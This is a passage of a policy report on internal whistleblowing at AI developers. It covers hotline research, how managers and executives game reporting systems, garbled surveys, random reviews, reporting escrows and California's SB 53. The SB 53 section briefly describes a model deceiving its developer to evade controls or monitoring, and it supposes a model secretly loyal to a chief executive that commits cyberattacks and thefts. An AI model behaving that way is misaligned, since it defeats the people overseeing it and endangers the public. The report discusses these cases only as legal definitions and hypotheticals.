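U4, an anti-corruption research center, notes that the version published in 2020 found a similar link with government fines. Companies with more reports had less legal trouble, which suggests that a busy hotline is not mainly a sign of a bad company. Stubben and Welch also found no evidence that active internal systems led to more reports to regulators.

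They think managers used the reports to fix problems early. That is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it, because good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Some of their other results are consistent with this second explanation. Companies with active systems tended to be older and more profitable, while companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less. An experiment that promoted the hotline at some randomly chosen companies and not at others would provide much stronger evidence.

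The study also pools reports about harassment, theft, safety and accounting. A company could receive hundreds of these and none about its chief executive, so a high count doesn't show that staff would dare to accuse a leader.

### A field test of corporate hotlines

A company can also have a low count because its hotline doesn't work. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested the hotlines of 250 randomly sampled large and mid-sized American companies. He called their phone lines and followed their web links to see whether he could make a report. He also sent written questions about four situations: financial manipulation, possible bribery, harassment and discrimination.

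In the bribery question, a city council member who could influence zoning decisions that affected the company wanted to use its parking lot for his child's school. Soltes asked for advice about things that might happen instead of alleging that they had. This gave the company a reason to reply without giving it enough detail to start an expensive investigation.

One fifth of the companies Soltes tested had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a dead web page. One supposedly anonymous email address accepted messages only from employees' company accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the phone thought Soltes had the wrong number, then got his number from caller ID and called back to offer to take an anonymous report.

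Once a question got through, more than 90% of companies responded promptly, which is good evidence that most companies don't simply ignore their hotlines. The quality of the answers is less reassuring. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the parking lot without asking for more details, about half approved the request and half refused it.

Soltes found that 13% of companies discouraged anonymity, for example by urging people to identify themselves. Companies with more regulatory violations in the previous three years were more likely to do so. They may have wanted names so they could investigate faster, or they may have preferred not to hear about problems.

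Soltes's test stopped at the first response, so it doesn't show how well companies investigate. He quotes a forensic audit manager at ADT, a security company, who found more than seven hotline calls, going back two years, about one scheme to take company assets. Nobody had investigated them properly. The scheme cost ADT more than $100,000, and the manager thought acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. The test also didn't include accusations against executives, so a company could have passed it and still sent a complaint about its chief executive to the chief executive.

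### The industry's own figures

The largest set of recent figures comes from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case-management software and so has an interest in presenting them as successful. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025. The table gives medians across these organizations.

| Measure | Median in 2025 |
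|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Anonymous reports | 55% |
| Anonymous reports whose author returned to follow up | 31% |
| Reports substantiated, fully or partly | 44% |
| Days to close a case | 28 |

Safecall (2026), another vendor, puts the anonymous share at 56%. Neither figure covers organizations that don't use these vendors, and NAVEX also leaves out any that received fewer than ten reports in the year.

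An organization's report count depends heavily on what it records. Organizations that logged conversations, emails and letters as well as hotline and web reports had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that logged only hotline and web reports. A company could therefore sharply lower its count by no longer recording what people tell their managers.

The substantiation rate is also easy to change, because NAVEX excludes cases closed for "insufficient information" from the calculation. Suppose a company closes 100 reports. Investigators confirm 30, reject 40 and close 30 for insufficient information, so the rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%. If they move 20 of the rejected reports into the "insufficient information" group, the rate rises to 30 out of 50, or 60%.

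Investigators substantiated only 16% of the reports in the database that alleged retaliation. Retaliation is difficult to prove, and some claims are no doubt mistaken. But companies usually judge these claims themselves, and to substantiate one they would have to admit to retaliating.

### Gaming by each party

| Who | What they may do | How it may appear in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Accuse a rival falsely | A report that investigators can't confirm |
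| Reporter | File a report just before an expected dismissal | A dismissal that looks like retaliation |
| Manager | Reclassify or delay a report, or talk someone out of making it | Fewer reports |
| Accused leader | Choose a friendly investigator | A case closed in the normal way |
| Accused leader | Call the issue a business disagreement | No misconduct case |
| Accused leader | Open a leak inquiry | A security case with no visible link to the report |

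Of these tactics, only the false accusation looks suspicious in the reporting records. The others can all look like ordinary administration, so a company that checks only for dishonest reporters will miss most of the ways people game its system.

Rodrigues (2022) describes legal protection for whistleblowers as a shield for sincere people and a sword for vengeful former employees. An employee who expects a bad review could game the system by filing a report so that any later dismissal looks like retaliation. But an honest employee might report at the same moment, because she has much less reason to keep quiet if she is about to lose her job anyway. A report's timing is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. The company should investigate the claim and, separately, check whether it had documented its reasons for any dismissal before the report.

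Hospital staff sometimes file hostile incident reports about colleagues, so false accusations are a risk. The economics paper *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* argues that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several US programs that pay whistleblowers. An internal hotline that pays nothing gives people even less financial reason to make false reports, though they may still do so out of spite or because of office politics.

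The same paper models penalties for fraudulent reports and finds that they work only if the legal system is accurate enough. An internal investigation under a chief executive's influence may well not be that accurate. An AI developer should punish a reporter only if someone independent finds that she knew her claim was false. Otherwise an engineer who might have misread a test will keep quiet.

In an article about Stubben and Welch's research, NAVEX Global (2018) reported that many executive teams had a "goal" of receiving no reports. They can achieve this by not telling staff about the hotline or making people uncomfortable about using it. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

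A former insider at an AI developer told AIWI that managers were automatically told who had attended training on internal whistleblowing. This is one person's account, and the company may only have wanted to track attendance, but an employee with a concern about her manager would have had good reason to skip the training.

Nobody knows how often accused leaders game reporting systems, because the evidence consists mostly of individual cases and practitioners' experience. Pari Center's *About That Confidential Employee Hotline* lists ways in which investigations go wrong. In one, a powerful chief executive or finance chief orders the head of compliance to end the inquiry. In another, a member of the board's audit committee forwards the report to the general counsel without realizing that the general counsel has a conflict of interest. A director can make that mistake without bad intent, and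 a written rule on where such reports go could prevent it.

A chief executive at an AI developer can probably dismiss a safety concern most easily by calling it a business disagreement, because that will often be partly true. He can say that he read the failed test and found it unconvincing, which may be enough to close the matter under OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns. A leak inquiry is riskier for him, as the attempt to identify an anonymous letter writer at Barclays showed, but he can justify it by pointing to real secrets.

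### How many reports are knowingly false?

The best available figures come from surveys that ask companies to classify the reports they received. *4 in 10 companies exposed to misconduct in their organization* (2025) describes a survey of 2,200 companies in seven countries, run by EQS Group, another vendor, with the Grisons university. The companies classed 61% of reports as relevant and substantial and 10% as abusive, meaning that the person reporting intended to damage the reputation of the company or an individual.

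The results from earlier editions and from Germany are similar. The 2021 figures are from the University of Applied Sciences of the Grisons' *Whistleblowing Report 2021* (2021), and the German figure for 2025 is from Compliance's *Whistleblowing Report 2025* (2025), an article in a German trade journal.

| Edition and country | Reports classed as abusive |
|---|---|
| 2018, Switzerland | 3% |
| 2021, Switzerland | 5.7% |
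| 2021, France | 6.4% |
| 2021, United Kingdom | 8.2% |
| 2021, Germany | 10.7% |
| 2025, Germany | 12% |
| 2025, all seven countries | 10% |

The rows don't show a reliable trend, because the editions cover different countries and the 2025 one includes complaints from customers and suppliers.

Most of the reports that were neither relevant nor abusive probably came from people who had chosen the wrong channel. The 2021 edition gives complaints about management style and technical problems as examples. A relevant report can also be sincere but wrong, and investigators will reject the engineer's report if she has misunderstood a test result. NAVEX's figures imply that a typical organization fails to substantiate 56% of the reports it reaches a conclusion on. This is far more than the share that companies call abusive, though the two sets of figures cover different companies.

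A report could also count as "abusive" without being knowingly false. The definition depends on the reporter's intention, so it could include a true report by somebody who hates her boss. Companies may also miss a clever lie, or call an embarrassing accusation malicious. Mislabeling an accusation as malicious seems most likely when the accused is a leader who can influence the classification. None of these surveys gives a separate figure for reports about chief executives.

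Companies that allowed anonymous reports did not have a higher share of abusive ones than companies that refused them. This is useful evidence against banning anonymity, but it doesn't show whether anonymous reports within a company are abusive more often than named ones. NAVEX compares the two kinds of report directly and finds that organizations substantiated about 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones. Anonymous reporters may be less careful, or investigators may struggle to confirm a report when they can't question the person who made it.

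Theo Nyreröd, a researcher quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *Major Study Busts the Myth of the Vengeful Whistleblower*, says there is no evidence that reporting channels attract a significant number of malicious reports. If the true share is close to 10%, calling the number insignificant is a little too strong. An AI developer should expect an occasional malicious accusation against an executive and plan to investigate it fairly, but such reports aren't common enough to justify demanding proof before looking into a report.

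### Sending test reports

A board could hire an outsider to repeat Soltes's test on its own company. The outsider might ask the hotline, "Suppose an executive wanted to leave a failed safety test out of the board's papers. Who should I tell?" The board could then see how long an answer took, who read the question and whether it reached the executive's staff.

Test reports can do harm if they contain false allegations. Compliance Week's *When academic studies and hoax hotline claims go off the rails* reports that a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore sent companies invented claims of insider trading and other misconduct during the pandemic. NAVEX's chief compliance officer estimated that 200 to 300 companies received them. Some began investigating, and a full internal investigation can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The university ended the study. Soltes, who also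 hadn't told companies about his study, defended his method by pointing out that he had sent hypothetical questions and accused nobody.

Unlike either researcher, a board can consent to the test on the company's behalf. Two or three independent directors should know about the test in advance so that they can stop any investigation it triggers. But a tester has no job to lose, so even a perfect result would show only that the channel works for people who are willing to use it.

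### Auditing closed cases

An outside reviewer could read closed cases to check whether the company classified them correctly, kept the accused from handling them, and followed up on the evidence. At NAVEX's median rate, an AI developer with 3,000 employees would receive about 50 reports a year, few enough for the reviewer to read them all. The reviewer should include cases closed as business disagreements or for lack of information, because managers can most easily hide a serious concern in those categories.

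The reviewer also needs to be independent of the people who handled the cases. ACFE and The IIA's *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program* notes that internal auditors and anti-fraud staff may run a hotline, investigate its reports and audit its effectiveness. An auditor who does all three would be checking their own work. Even an independent reviewer can't find a complaint that a manager talked someone out of making. There also seems to be little published evidence on how much such audits improve reporting.

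### Surveying people who stayed silent

Only a survey of all staff can estimate uptake, the share of people with a concern who report it. Its questions could cover whether staff had a concern about a senior leader in the past year, whether they told anyone who could act, and if not, why. If 20 people had such a concern and two reported it, uptake was 10%.

With numbers this small, one more report would raise uptake to 15%, so the board should pay as much attention to the reasons people give as to the percentage. An outside body should collect the answers and avoid publishing results for small teams. The most frightened people may still not answer, which would make uptake look better than it is.

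Surveys can reach people who would not appear in a hotline's records. In AIWI's research among AI company insiders, many did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and some suspected that reporting would be useless or even a trap. One wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. These respondents may not be typical, since people who distrust their employer have more reason to talk to AIWI.

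### Measuring without targets

Welch says in Financial Advisor's *Whistleblowing Can Signal That Your Firm Is Doing Something Right* that boards should demand data on internal reporting. This is good advice, but boards should not set a target for the number of reports. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count has a reason to discourage reports, while one who is rewarded for a high count can encourage trivial complaints. A target for closing cases quickly has a similar flaw, because the fastest way to close a difficult case is to stop investigating it.

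A board could use these measures together:

| Measure | What it helps to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff with a concern about a leader who reported it | Uptake | Frightened staff may not answer the survey |
| Time until someone independent of the accused reads a test question | Routing | Managers may learn that a test is under way |
| Share of closed cases that an outside reviewer would have classified differently | Gaming by managers and leaders | Some concerns never enter the records |
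| Share of reporters who have left a year later, compared with similar colleagues | Protection | The company can't track anonymous reporters |

The count becomes useful when the board reads it alongside the survey. Suppose 40 employees have concerns in each of two years, but the number who report them falls from 20 to 10. If the directors see only the count, the company seems to have halved its problems. With the survey, they can see that the share of concerned employees who report has dropped from 50% to 25%, and can ask what happened to the people who reported in the first year.

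## Can a reporter stay anonymous when few people knew?

A staff survey about leaders works only if people believe nobody can trace their answers to them. That is hard to believe when the question is about a chief executive and only a few people know the answer. The anonymous reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic can hide a reporter's name, but when few people knew about the concern, a leader may still be able to work out who reported it.

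### The anonymity set

The anonymity set is the group of people who could plausibly have written an anonymous report. Suppose five employees know about the failed test from the opening example, and the chief executive learns that one of them has reported it. If he knows nothing else, he has a one in five chance of guessing who it was. Details in the report then narrow the group.

| What the report contains | People who fit | Chance that the engineer wrote it |
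|---|---|---|
| The fact that the test failed | 5 | 20% |
| A remark from a meeting that four of them attended | 4 | 25% |
| A figure from a file that only two of the four opened | 2 | 50% |
| Wording three times as typical of her as of the other person | 2 | 75% |

The remark and the figure would make the report much easier for an investigator to check. If the engineer leaves them out, she lowers both the chance of a fix (p in the first section's rule) and her risk of punishment (r). She could disguise her style by having an AI model rewrite the text, but using her employer's model would be unwise because the company may keep the logs.

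The chief executive also doesn't need to be certain who reported. He loses little by leaving all four people out of the next meeting. An engineer who says nothing is therefore still at risk if a colleague reports, so she should consider how much reporting would add to that risk. A company can reduce the added risk by making reports harder to trace, or by making people who report and people who stay silent look more alike from the outside.

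### Adding false reports on purpose

Garbling means adding random false entries to reports so that no single entry proves who reported. Suppose a survey asks all staff whether a senior leader has hidden a safety problem from them or the board in the past year. The software records every "yes" as "yes", but it also turns a random share of the "no" answers, g, into "yes". If t is the share of staff who really answered "yes", the share of recorded "yes" answers will be about

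g + (1 − g)t

The board knows g because it chose it, so it can work backwards:

t = (recorded share − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose the software has a 20% chance of changing each "no" to a "yes" (g = 0.2), and it records 36 "yes" answers from 100 staff. The estimated share who really answered "yes" (t) is (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 20%. That means about 20 of the recorded "yes" answers are real and about 16 were changed from "no". If somebody leaks the records, a person with a "yes" next to her name has about a 56% chance (20 in 36) of having given that answer.

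A 56% chance that a recorded "yes" is genuine may not reassure someone whose boss punishes people on suspicion. The protection is stronger when the problem is rarer. If only two of the 100 had answered "yes", the software would record about 22 "yes" answers, and each would have a 9% chance of being genuine.

Garbling makes the estimate less precise. In the first example, chance would typically make it four or five percentage points too high or too low. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, show how to reduce this error by fixing in advance how many answers the software will set to "yes". If it selects exactly 20 of the 100 people before the survey starts, the typical error falls to about two points. But a fixed number gives less protection. If the software always selects two people in a team of ten and the leaked records show three "yes" answers,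 at least one must be real.

Garbling doesn't work well when only five people know the secret. If g, the chance that the software records a "no" as a "yes", is 0.2, the probability of exactly one recorded "yes" is 41% whether one of the five reported the problem or none did, so the board would learn nothing from a single "yes". With a lower g the board would learn more, but so would a chief executive who got hold of the records. The board is also unlikely to know which five people to ask, and if it surveys 1,000 staff, one true "yes" will be mixed in with about 200 false ones.

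The older method of randomized response leaves the randomizing to the person answering. She rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it shows one or two, and otherwise tells the truth. Boudreau and colleagues argue that this is poorly suited to regular use inside a company, because frightened people ignore the die and say "no". Once enough people do that, a "yes" points to a real complaint again. If the software changes the answers instead, staff can't undo the protection this way, but they have to trust whoever runs the software.

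### Why a predictable response silences people

Garbled records don't help much if the company's next step reveals who reported. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyze this problem as a game with three players. In the engineer's case, the board wants to stop wrongdoing, the chief executive may commit it, and the engineer sees it. The board can't verify her report. The chief executive can't see the report, but he can see whether the board intervenes and can threaten to punish her if it does.

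If the board sends in reviewers after every complaint and at no other time, the chief executive knows when they arrive that somebody has complained. If he threatens to punish a potential reporter and she stays silent, no reviewers come and he never has to carry out the threat. A board that acts on every complaint, and only then, may therefore stop receiving them.

Now suppose the board also reviews one release in five at random. The chief executive can't tell which reviews followed a complaint, so to keep his threat believable he has to punish the engineer after any review. Suppose, for illustration, that losing her would cost his project $3 million. His threat then costs him an average of 0.2 × $3 million, or $600,000, per release, even if she never reports anything. If hiding a failed test is worth less than that to him, he is better off not hiding it. The engineer also has less to lose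 by reporting, because a random review could get her punished even if she stays silent.

The argument is weaker when retaliation costs little. Leaving the engineer out of meetings might cost the chief executive only $50,000, and the random reviews would then add just $10,000 to the cost of his threat. He could also wait to punish her until he has other evidence that she made the report, such as an access log. Random reviews therefore protect better against dismissal than against quiet exclusion.

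Random checks of releases, modeled on hospital record reviews, could also help keep reporters anonymous. The reviewers would have to ask for the same records every time, such as all failed tests and everything the directors saw. If they asked about one particular test, the chief executive would know that someone had pointed them to it. Some reviews would also have to happen before a release, because a check six months later would not help an engineer who wants to stop a launch in two weeks.

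Boudreau and colleagues conclude from the model that an organization should begin with mild consequences and make its response to reports less predictable until people are willing to complain. It can then increase the consequences while keeping the response just as unpredictable. A board that begins by promising to dismiss any executive who hides a test would have the order wrong.

### A test with garment workers

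Boudreau and colleagues tried garbling at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose managers wanted to know more about how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a university institute telephoned 2,245 workers at two factories, outside working hours. They asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

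The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. Some answered directly. For others, the survey system changed one "no" in five to "yes", and the interviewer explained this before asking the questions. They also tested two simpler ideas, chatting with workers first to build trust and not asking them to name their team or supervisor.

| Behavior by the supervisor | Reported in the basic survey | Increase with garbling |
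|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

These effects are large, especially for the two more serious kinds of harassment. The friendly conversation had no reliable effect overall and may have made men more guarded. Leaving out the team and supervisor also had no reliable effect, although it greatly enlarged the group of people who could have given an answer. Both estimates are imprecise, so these changes may have helped a little.

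The experiment also gives a rough estimate of the share of harassment cases that workers reported to the company. Among workers who answered directly, 2.8% reported sexual harassment, and about two thirds of those said they had also told the company. The company should therefore have known about harassment of roughly 1.9% of workers. With garbling, the estimated share who had experienced harassment was 7.7%, which may still be too low. If the workers who disclosed harassment only because of garbling had not told the company, its own channels had received reports of about a quarter of the cases.

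It is less clear why garbling worked. The script also told workers that the system made it safe to report a problem, and that reassurance alone may have persuaded some of them. Two results count against this explanation. More than 90% of workers in the garbled version correctly answered both questions about how it worked. And when interviewers then asked a sensitive question without garbling, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, those workers were no more likely than the others to say "yes". Boudreau and colleagues accept that these results don't settle the matter, and suggest a trial in which the system changes only one answer in 100 but the interviewer gives the same reassurance.

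Some of the increase could also have been false accusations, since a worker who wanted a supervisor's job might have used the cover to lie. The researchers checked whether the effect was larger among workers with enough schooling to become supervisors and found no consistent pattern.

An AI developer might not get similar results. The company received only overall figures and took no action against individual supervisors, so the experiment covers only the first step of the sequence. Workers might answer differently if a "yes" could lead to an investigation. The interviewers also heard the real answers, so the workers had to trust at least one person. Engineers might prefer to type their answers, but because they know better than most people what software can log, they might not trust the software either.

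### Reporting escrows

A reporting escrow is a service that holds a report sealed until something specific happens, usually a second report about the same person. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed it mainly for sexual harassment at universities and suggested that it could also help whistleblowers. At an AI developer it might work like this:

1. The engineer writes down what she saw, attaches her evidence and names the executive.
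2. The escrow agent, who should be independent of the company, stores the report with its date and tells nobody.
3. If a second employee names the same executive, the agent checks that the two accusations are similar enough to belong together.
4. The agent sends both reports at the same time to a recipient specified in advance, such as an independent director.

The engineer can still report directly at any time. The escrow's main attraction is that she never has to be the only accuser. Neither employee knows whether the other report exists, so if both describe the same behavior, they are unlikely to have copied each other. The dated record also preserves details she might forget, but the executive has no matching record. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting people who fear an accusation deposit their own accounts too.

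An escrow can also reduce the number of concerns that reach anyone, because some people who would have reported directly will deposit a report and wait for a match. Ayres and Unkovic simulated this for professors who harass up to four students, using guesses collected informally from professors and students. When they assumed 10% of victims would complain directly, an escrow raised the average chance of an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. For a professor who harassed only one student, it lowered the chance from 10% to 9.5%. Nearly three quarters of the deposited reports went unmatched, and this rose to 97% when the escrow required three reports instead of two. When they assumed 70% of victims would complain directly, the escrow made investigations slightly less likely overall.

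The same trade-off applies to the five people who know about the failed test. If each has a 5% chance of reporting directly, as assumed earlier, the board has a 23% chance of hearing about it. If the company replaces direct reports with an escrow that needs two reports, and each person becomes four times as likely to report, the chance of a match is only 26%. If each person becomes only twice as likely to report, it falls to 8%. A match might also come too late, since nobody can predict when a second person will report.

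An escrow works much better when a leader repeats the behavior. A chief executive who overrides three failed tests in two years will probably have several groups of witnesses, and the escrow can connect their reports even if the groups don't know about one another.

Boudreau and colleagues doubt that escrows would catch most harassment, because the victims in their data seemed isolated. When at least one surveyed worker in a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that another did was only 8%. But that calculation included an average of only seven workers per team, while the teams averaged 53 members. At a harassment rate of 7.7%, a team of 53 would have about four victims, so many of the workers who seemed isolated may have had harassed colleagues who weren't included. An escrow open to everyone might find more matches than the 8% suggests, if enough victims used it.

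Requiring several accusers can also make their reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser who faces a punishment that is severe compared with what he gains from the abuse. After abusing one person, he has good reason to leave the others alone. Each victim then has reason to think that nobody else has a complaint, but wants to report only if others will. People end up deciding whether to report by guessing what others will do, so their reports provide very little evidence of what happened. One of the remedies in the model is a milder punishment. A chief executive could respond to an escrow in a similar way, by making sure that no two employees see the same problem.

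### Callisto and Psst

Callisto, a nonprofit that began on American university campuses, built the best-known working escrow. It lets survivors of sexual assault keep an encrypted record and enter details that identify the person who assaulted them. If another survivor identifies the same person, a counselor contacts each survivor about their options. The system is suited to detecting serial offenders, whom survivors can usually name.

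Psst, another nonprofit, runs a comparable service called the Safe for people who work in technology or government. It opened in January 2025, according to TIME. A user can ask to speak to one of Psst's lawyers immediately for free, or can deposit information and ask the lawyers to do nothing unless someone else raises a similar concern. Psst puts the two people in touch only if both agree. They can then discuss what to do, including whether to file a lawsuit.

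Psst users write a detailed description of their concern, and Psst encrypts everything they save. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab describes its newer design. This system is meant to check that the user works at the organization, then store the disclosure so that nobody can read it until enough reports concern the same company and subject. It then unlocks those reports for review.

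Verifying that someone is an insider without learning who she is takes care. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* points out that ordinary login services, such as Facebook's, reveal personal information. The lab therefore built separate verification tools. No such tool can protect an engineer who opens Psst's site on her work laptop, and Psst warns users that their employer may already have logged the visit.

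Matching reports by company and subject is probably better for AI safety concerns than matching them by the name of the accused. One engineer may know that a test failed, while another knows only that a page disappeared from the directors' papers. Perhaps neither can name the person responsible, but together they know most of what happened. But a broad definition of "subject" could match reports that have little in common.

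Psst doesn't appear to publish how many people have used the Safe or how many matches it has made, so outsiders can't yet judge its success. The Safe operates outside the companies it covers, so a match goes first to lawyers, not to the directors who could delay a release. An AI developer could ask an independent ombuds to run an internal version that sends matched reports to those directors.

### When the reporters are lying

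Two employees who want to remove an executive can agree on a story and each file a report, which is enough to trigger an escrow that needs two. Ayres and Unkovic recognize that this collusion may be harder to detect with an escrow than with direct complaints. An investigator should therefore respond to a match by looking for evidence and checking whether the two reporters know each other.

The accused can also abuse an escrow. Ayres and Unkovic worry about people who deposit a false complaint to find out whether anyone else has made one. A chief executive could ask a loyal employee to do this, and the employee would pass any check that he works at the company. If the system then introduced him to the engineer, she would have revealed herself to someone acting for the chief executive. Psst's requirement that both people agree gives her some protection, but she can't know his motives. It would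 be safer to send the matched reports to an independent investigator and keep the two reporters apart until the investigator has spoken to each of them.

Lying is less of a problem in a large garbled survey. If five people in 100 falsely report a concern, they raise the estimate by about five percentage points, which might prompt a wider inquiry but can't establish that any particular person did something wrong. Random reviews also limit the damage, because a false report leads only to a check that could have happened anyway.

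### Which method suits which concern

| Method | Only one witness | An event that happened once | Detail that reveals the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous line | Gives almost no protection | Can work if many people knew | Forces a choice between safety and usefulness |
| Garbled survey | Protects her, but her answer is lost in the noise | Too imprecise to detect it | No problem, because a "yes" contains no detail |
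| Random reviews | Can hide that she reported | Can find it if reviewers see the original records | Little problem if reviewers always ask for the same records |
| Escrow | Never releases her report | Needs a second witness, perhaps within days | Hidden until release, then exposed |
| Named report | Works if she has real protection | Works if she has real protection | No longer matters |

Garbled surveys work best for detecting patterns, such as whether staff in one division think leaders routinely hide bad test results. The board should survey a large group and treat a worrying result as a reason to investigate the division, since the survey can't identify a culprit. At a company with 50 employees, the results would be too noisy to be of much use.

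Escrows work best for repeated conduct by the same leader, especially when each incident looks too minor or ambiguous to report on its own. A threshold of two reports seems sensible. The escrow agent should regularly remind people that they can report directly, so that a serious concern doesn't sit unread for years because everyone is waiting for someone else to report.

The engineer's concern is about one release, very few people know about it, and the evidence is technical. She should probably report it under her own name to someone who is independent of the chief executive and will keep her name confidential. The chief executive may well work out who she is anyway, and giving her name lets the recipient question her, check her evidence and watch for retaliation. Reporting by name also avoids the legal weakness of telling only an ombuds. A dated escrow deposit could still be a useful backup,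 because it would prove what she knew before anyone had a reason to punish her.

Giving her name is reasonable for a reporter only if the company will actually protect her. In the first section's example, a fix was worth $1 million to her and punishment would cost her $2 million. Suppose an anonymous report has a 20% chance of success and a 25% chance of leading to punishment. She would stay silent, because her expected gain of $200,000 is less than her expected loss of $500,000. If using her name doubles the chance of success to 40%, she reports only if the chance of punishment is below 20%, so the company would have to make her safer than the 25% risk she faced when anonymous.

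## Which laws protect the people who report, and do they work?

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, two main laws protect employees from retaliation for reporting concerns. The older one, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to a public authority or to someone at the company with the power to deal with it. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and also protects some employees who report dangers that may be legal.

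### Who can use SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have extra duties.

The whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces in full, gives its main protections to "covered employees". Under the definitions, also on FindLaw, these are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

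- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

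It is unclear how many employees this definition covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The engineer from the opening example very probably qualifies if she ran the failed test, but she may not if she works on the product and only heard about the test.

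A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

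- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to follow the company's published safety framework. Other employees can report these violations under the older law.

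Protection is strongest for employees who report concealment. If the chief executive hid the failed test and the company then misled the public about the model's catastrophic risks, any employee who reported the false statement would be protected. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If he released the model without hiding the failed test and broke no commitment, only a covered employee has protection, and only if the danger is large enough.

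A leader's attempt to gain private control of AI systems may fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks and thefts of any size that a person directs a model to commit. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be following his orders, so its cyberattacks and thefts might be excluded too. An engineer who reported it could argue that the model was evading its users' control, but that reading of the law is untested.

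SB 53's protection also depends on who receives her report. It covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators. A board member presumably has authority over her, but a court could read "authority" to cover only her managers. A company could reduce this doubt by naming an independent director as a recipient in its reporting policy.

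### The anonymous channel and the accused officer

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee who reported monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. OpenAI's published policy lets Compliance decide whether a safety concern goes to the board, but the quarterly requirement should get a covered employee's report to the directors anyway.

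The quarterly briefing goes to the company's officers, including its chief executive, so he would normally receive the engineer's report. But if she has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director, SB 53 does not require the company to share the report with that person.

This exception is useful but weak. It removes the company's duty to tell the chief executive about the report, but does not forbid anyone to tell him. Officers who work under him still receive it, and SB 53 doesn't specify who should investigate. The exception also applies only if the report alleges wrongdoing. If the engineer describes the failed test and blames nobody, the company must share her report with the chief executive. She therefore has a reason to accuse him even if she thinks he made an honest mistake, much as she does under OpenAI's own procedure.

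LawAI also found that an employee can use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but to win a retaliation claim under the same section she needs "reasonable cause" for that belief. An engineer with a sincere but poorly supported concern could use the channel correctly, lose her job after her identity leaked, and have no claim under that section.

SB 53 may produce some figures on how often it is used, because it requires the Attorney General to send the governor and legislature an anonymized, aggregated report on disclosures each year.

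### Should the law protect more people?

Early drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that lawmakers replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, which narrowed who could report and what. A contractor who tests models for dangerous abilities now has no clear protection, and neither does a non-executive director who takes evidence about the chief executive to the Attorney General.

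Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the late changes also removed protection for outside evaluators. A developer can use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from going to the board or a regulator, even if the developer ignores a serious finding. This omission matters because evaluators don't depend on the chief executive for promotion and can often judge a failed test as well as the company's own staff can.

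Critics also object to the harm threshold. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that hundreds of deaths might not qualify either if they happened in separate incidents. It is very hard to estimate how many people a new model might kill, and Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". Staff may therefore stay silent for fear of getting the number wrong.

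The law protects employees somewhat more than these criticisms suggest. The engineer needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, which is much less than proof. Covered employees can also warn about a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. The Public Press reads the law as mostly protecting people only after harm has occurred, but the injuries and deaths in the list of critical safety incidents help define who is covered and don't limit those employees to reporting past harm.

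There is a reasonable case for a narrow law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that if too many people are protected, more of them will use the protection unfairly against companies. He also wanted to protect trade secrets. LawAI says the staff responsible for critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed.

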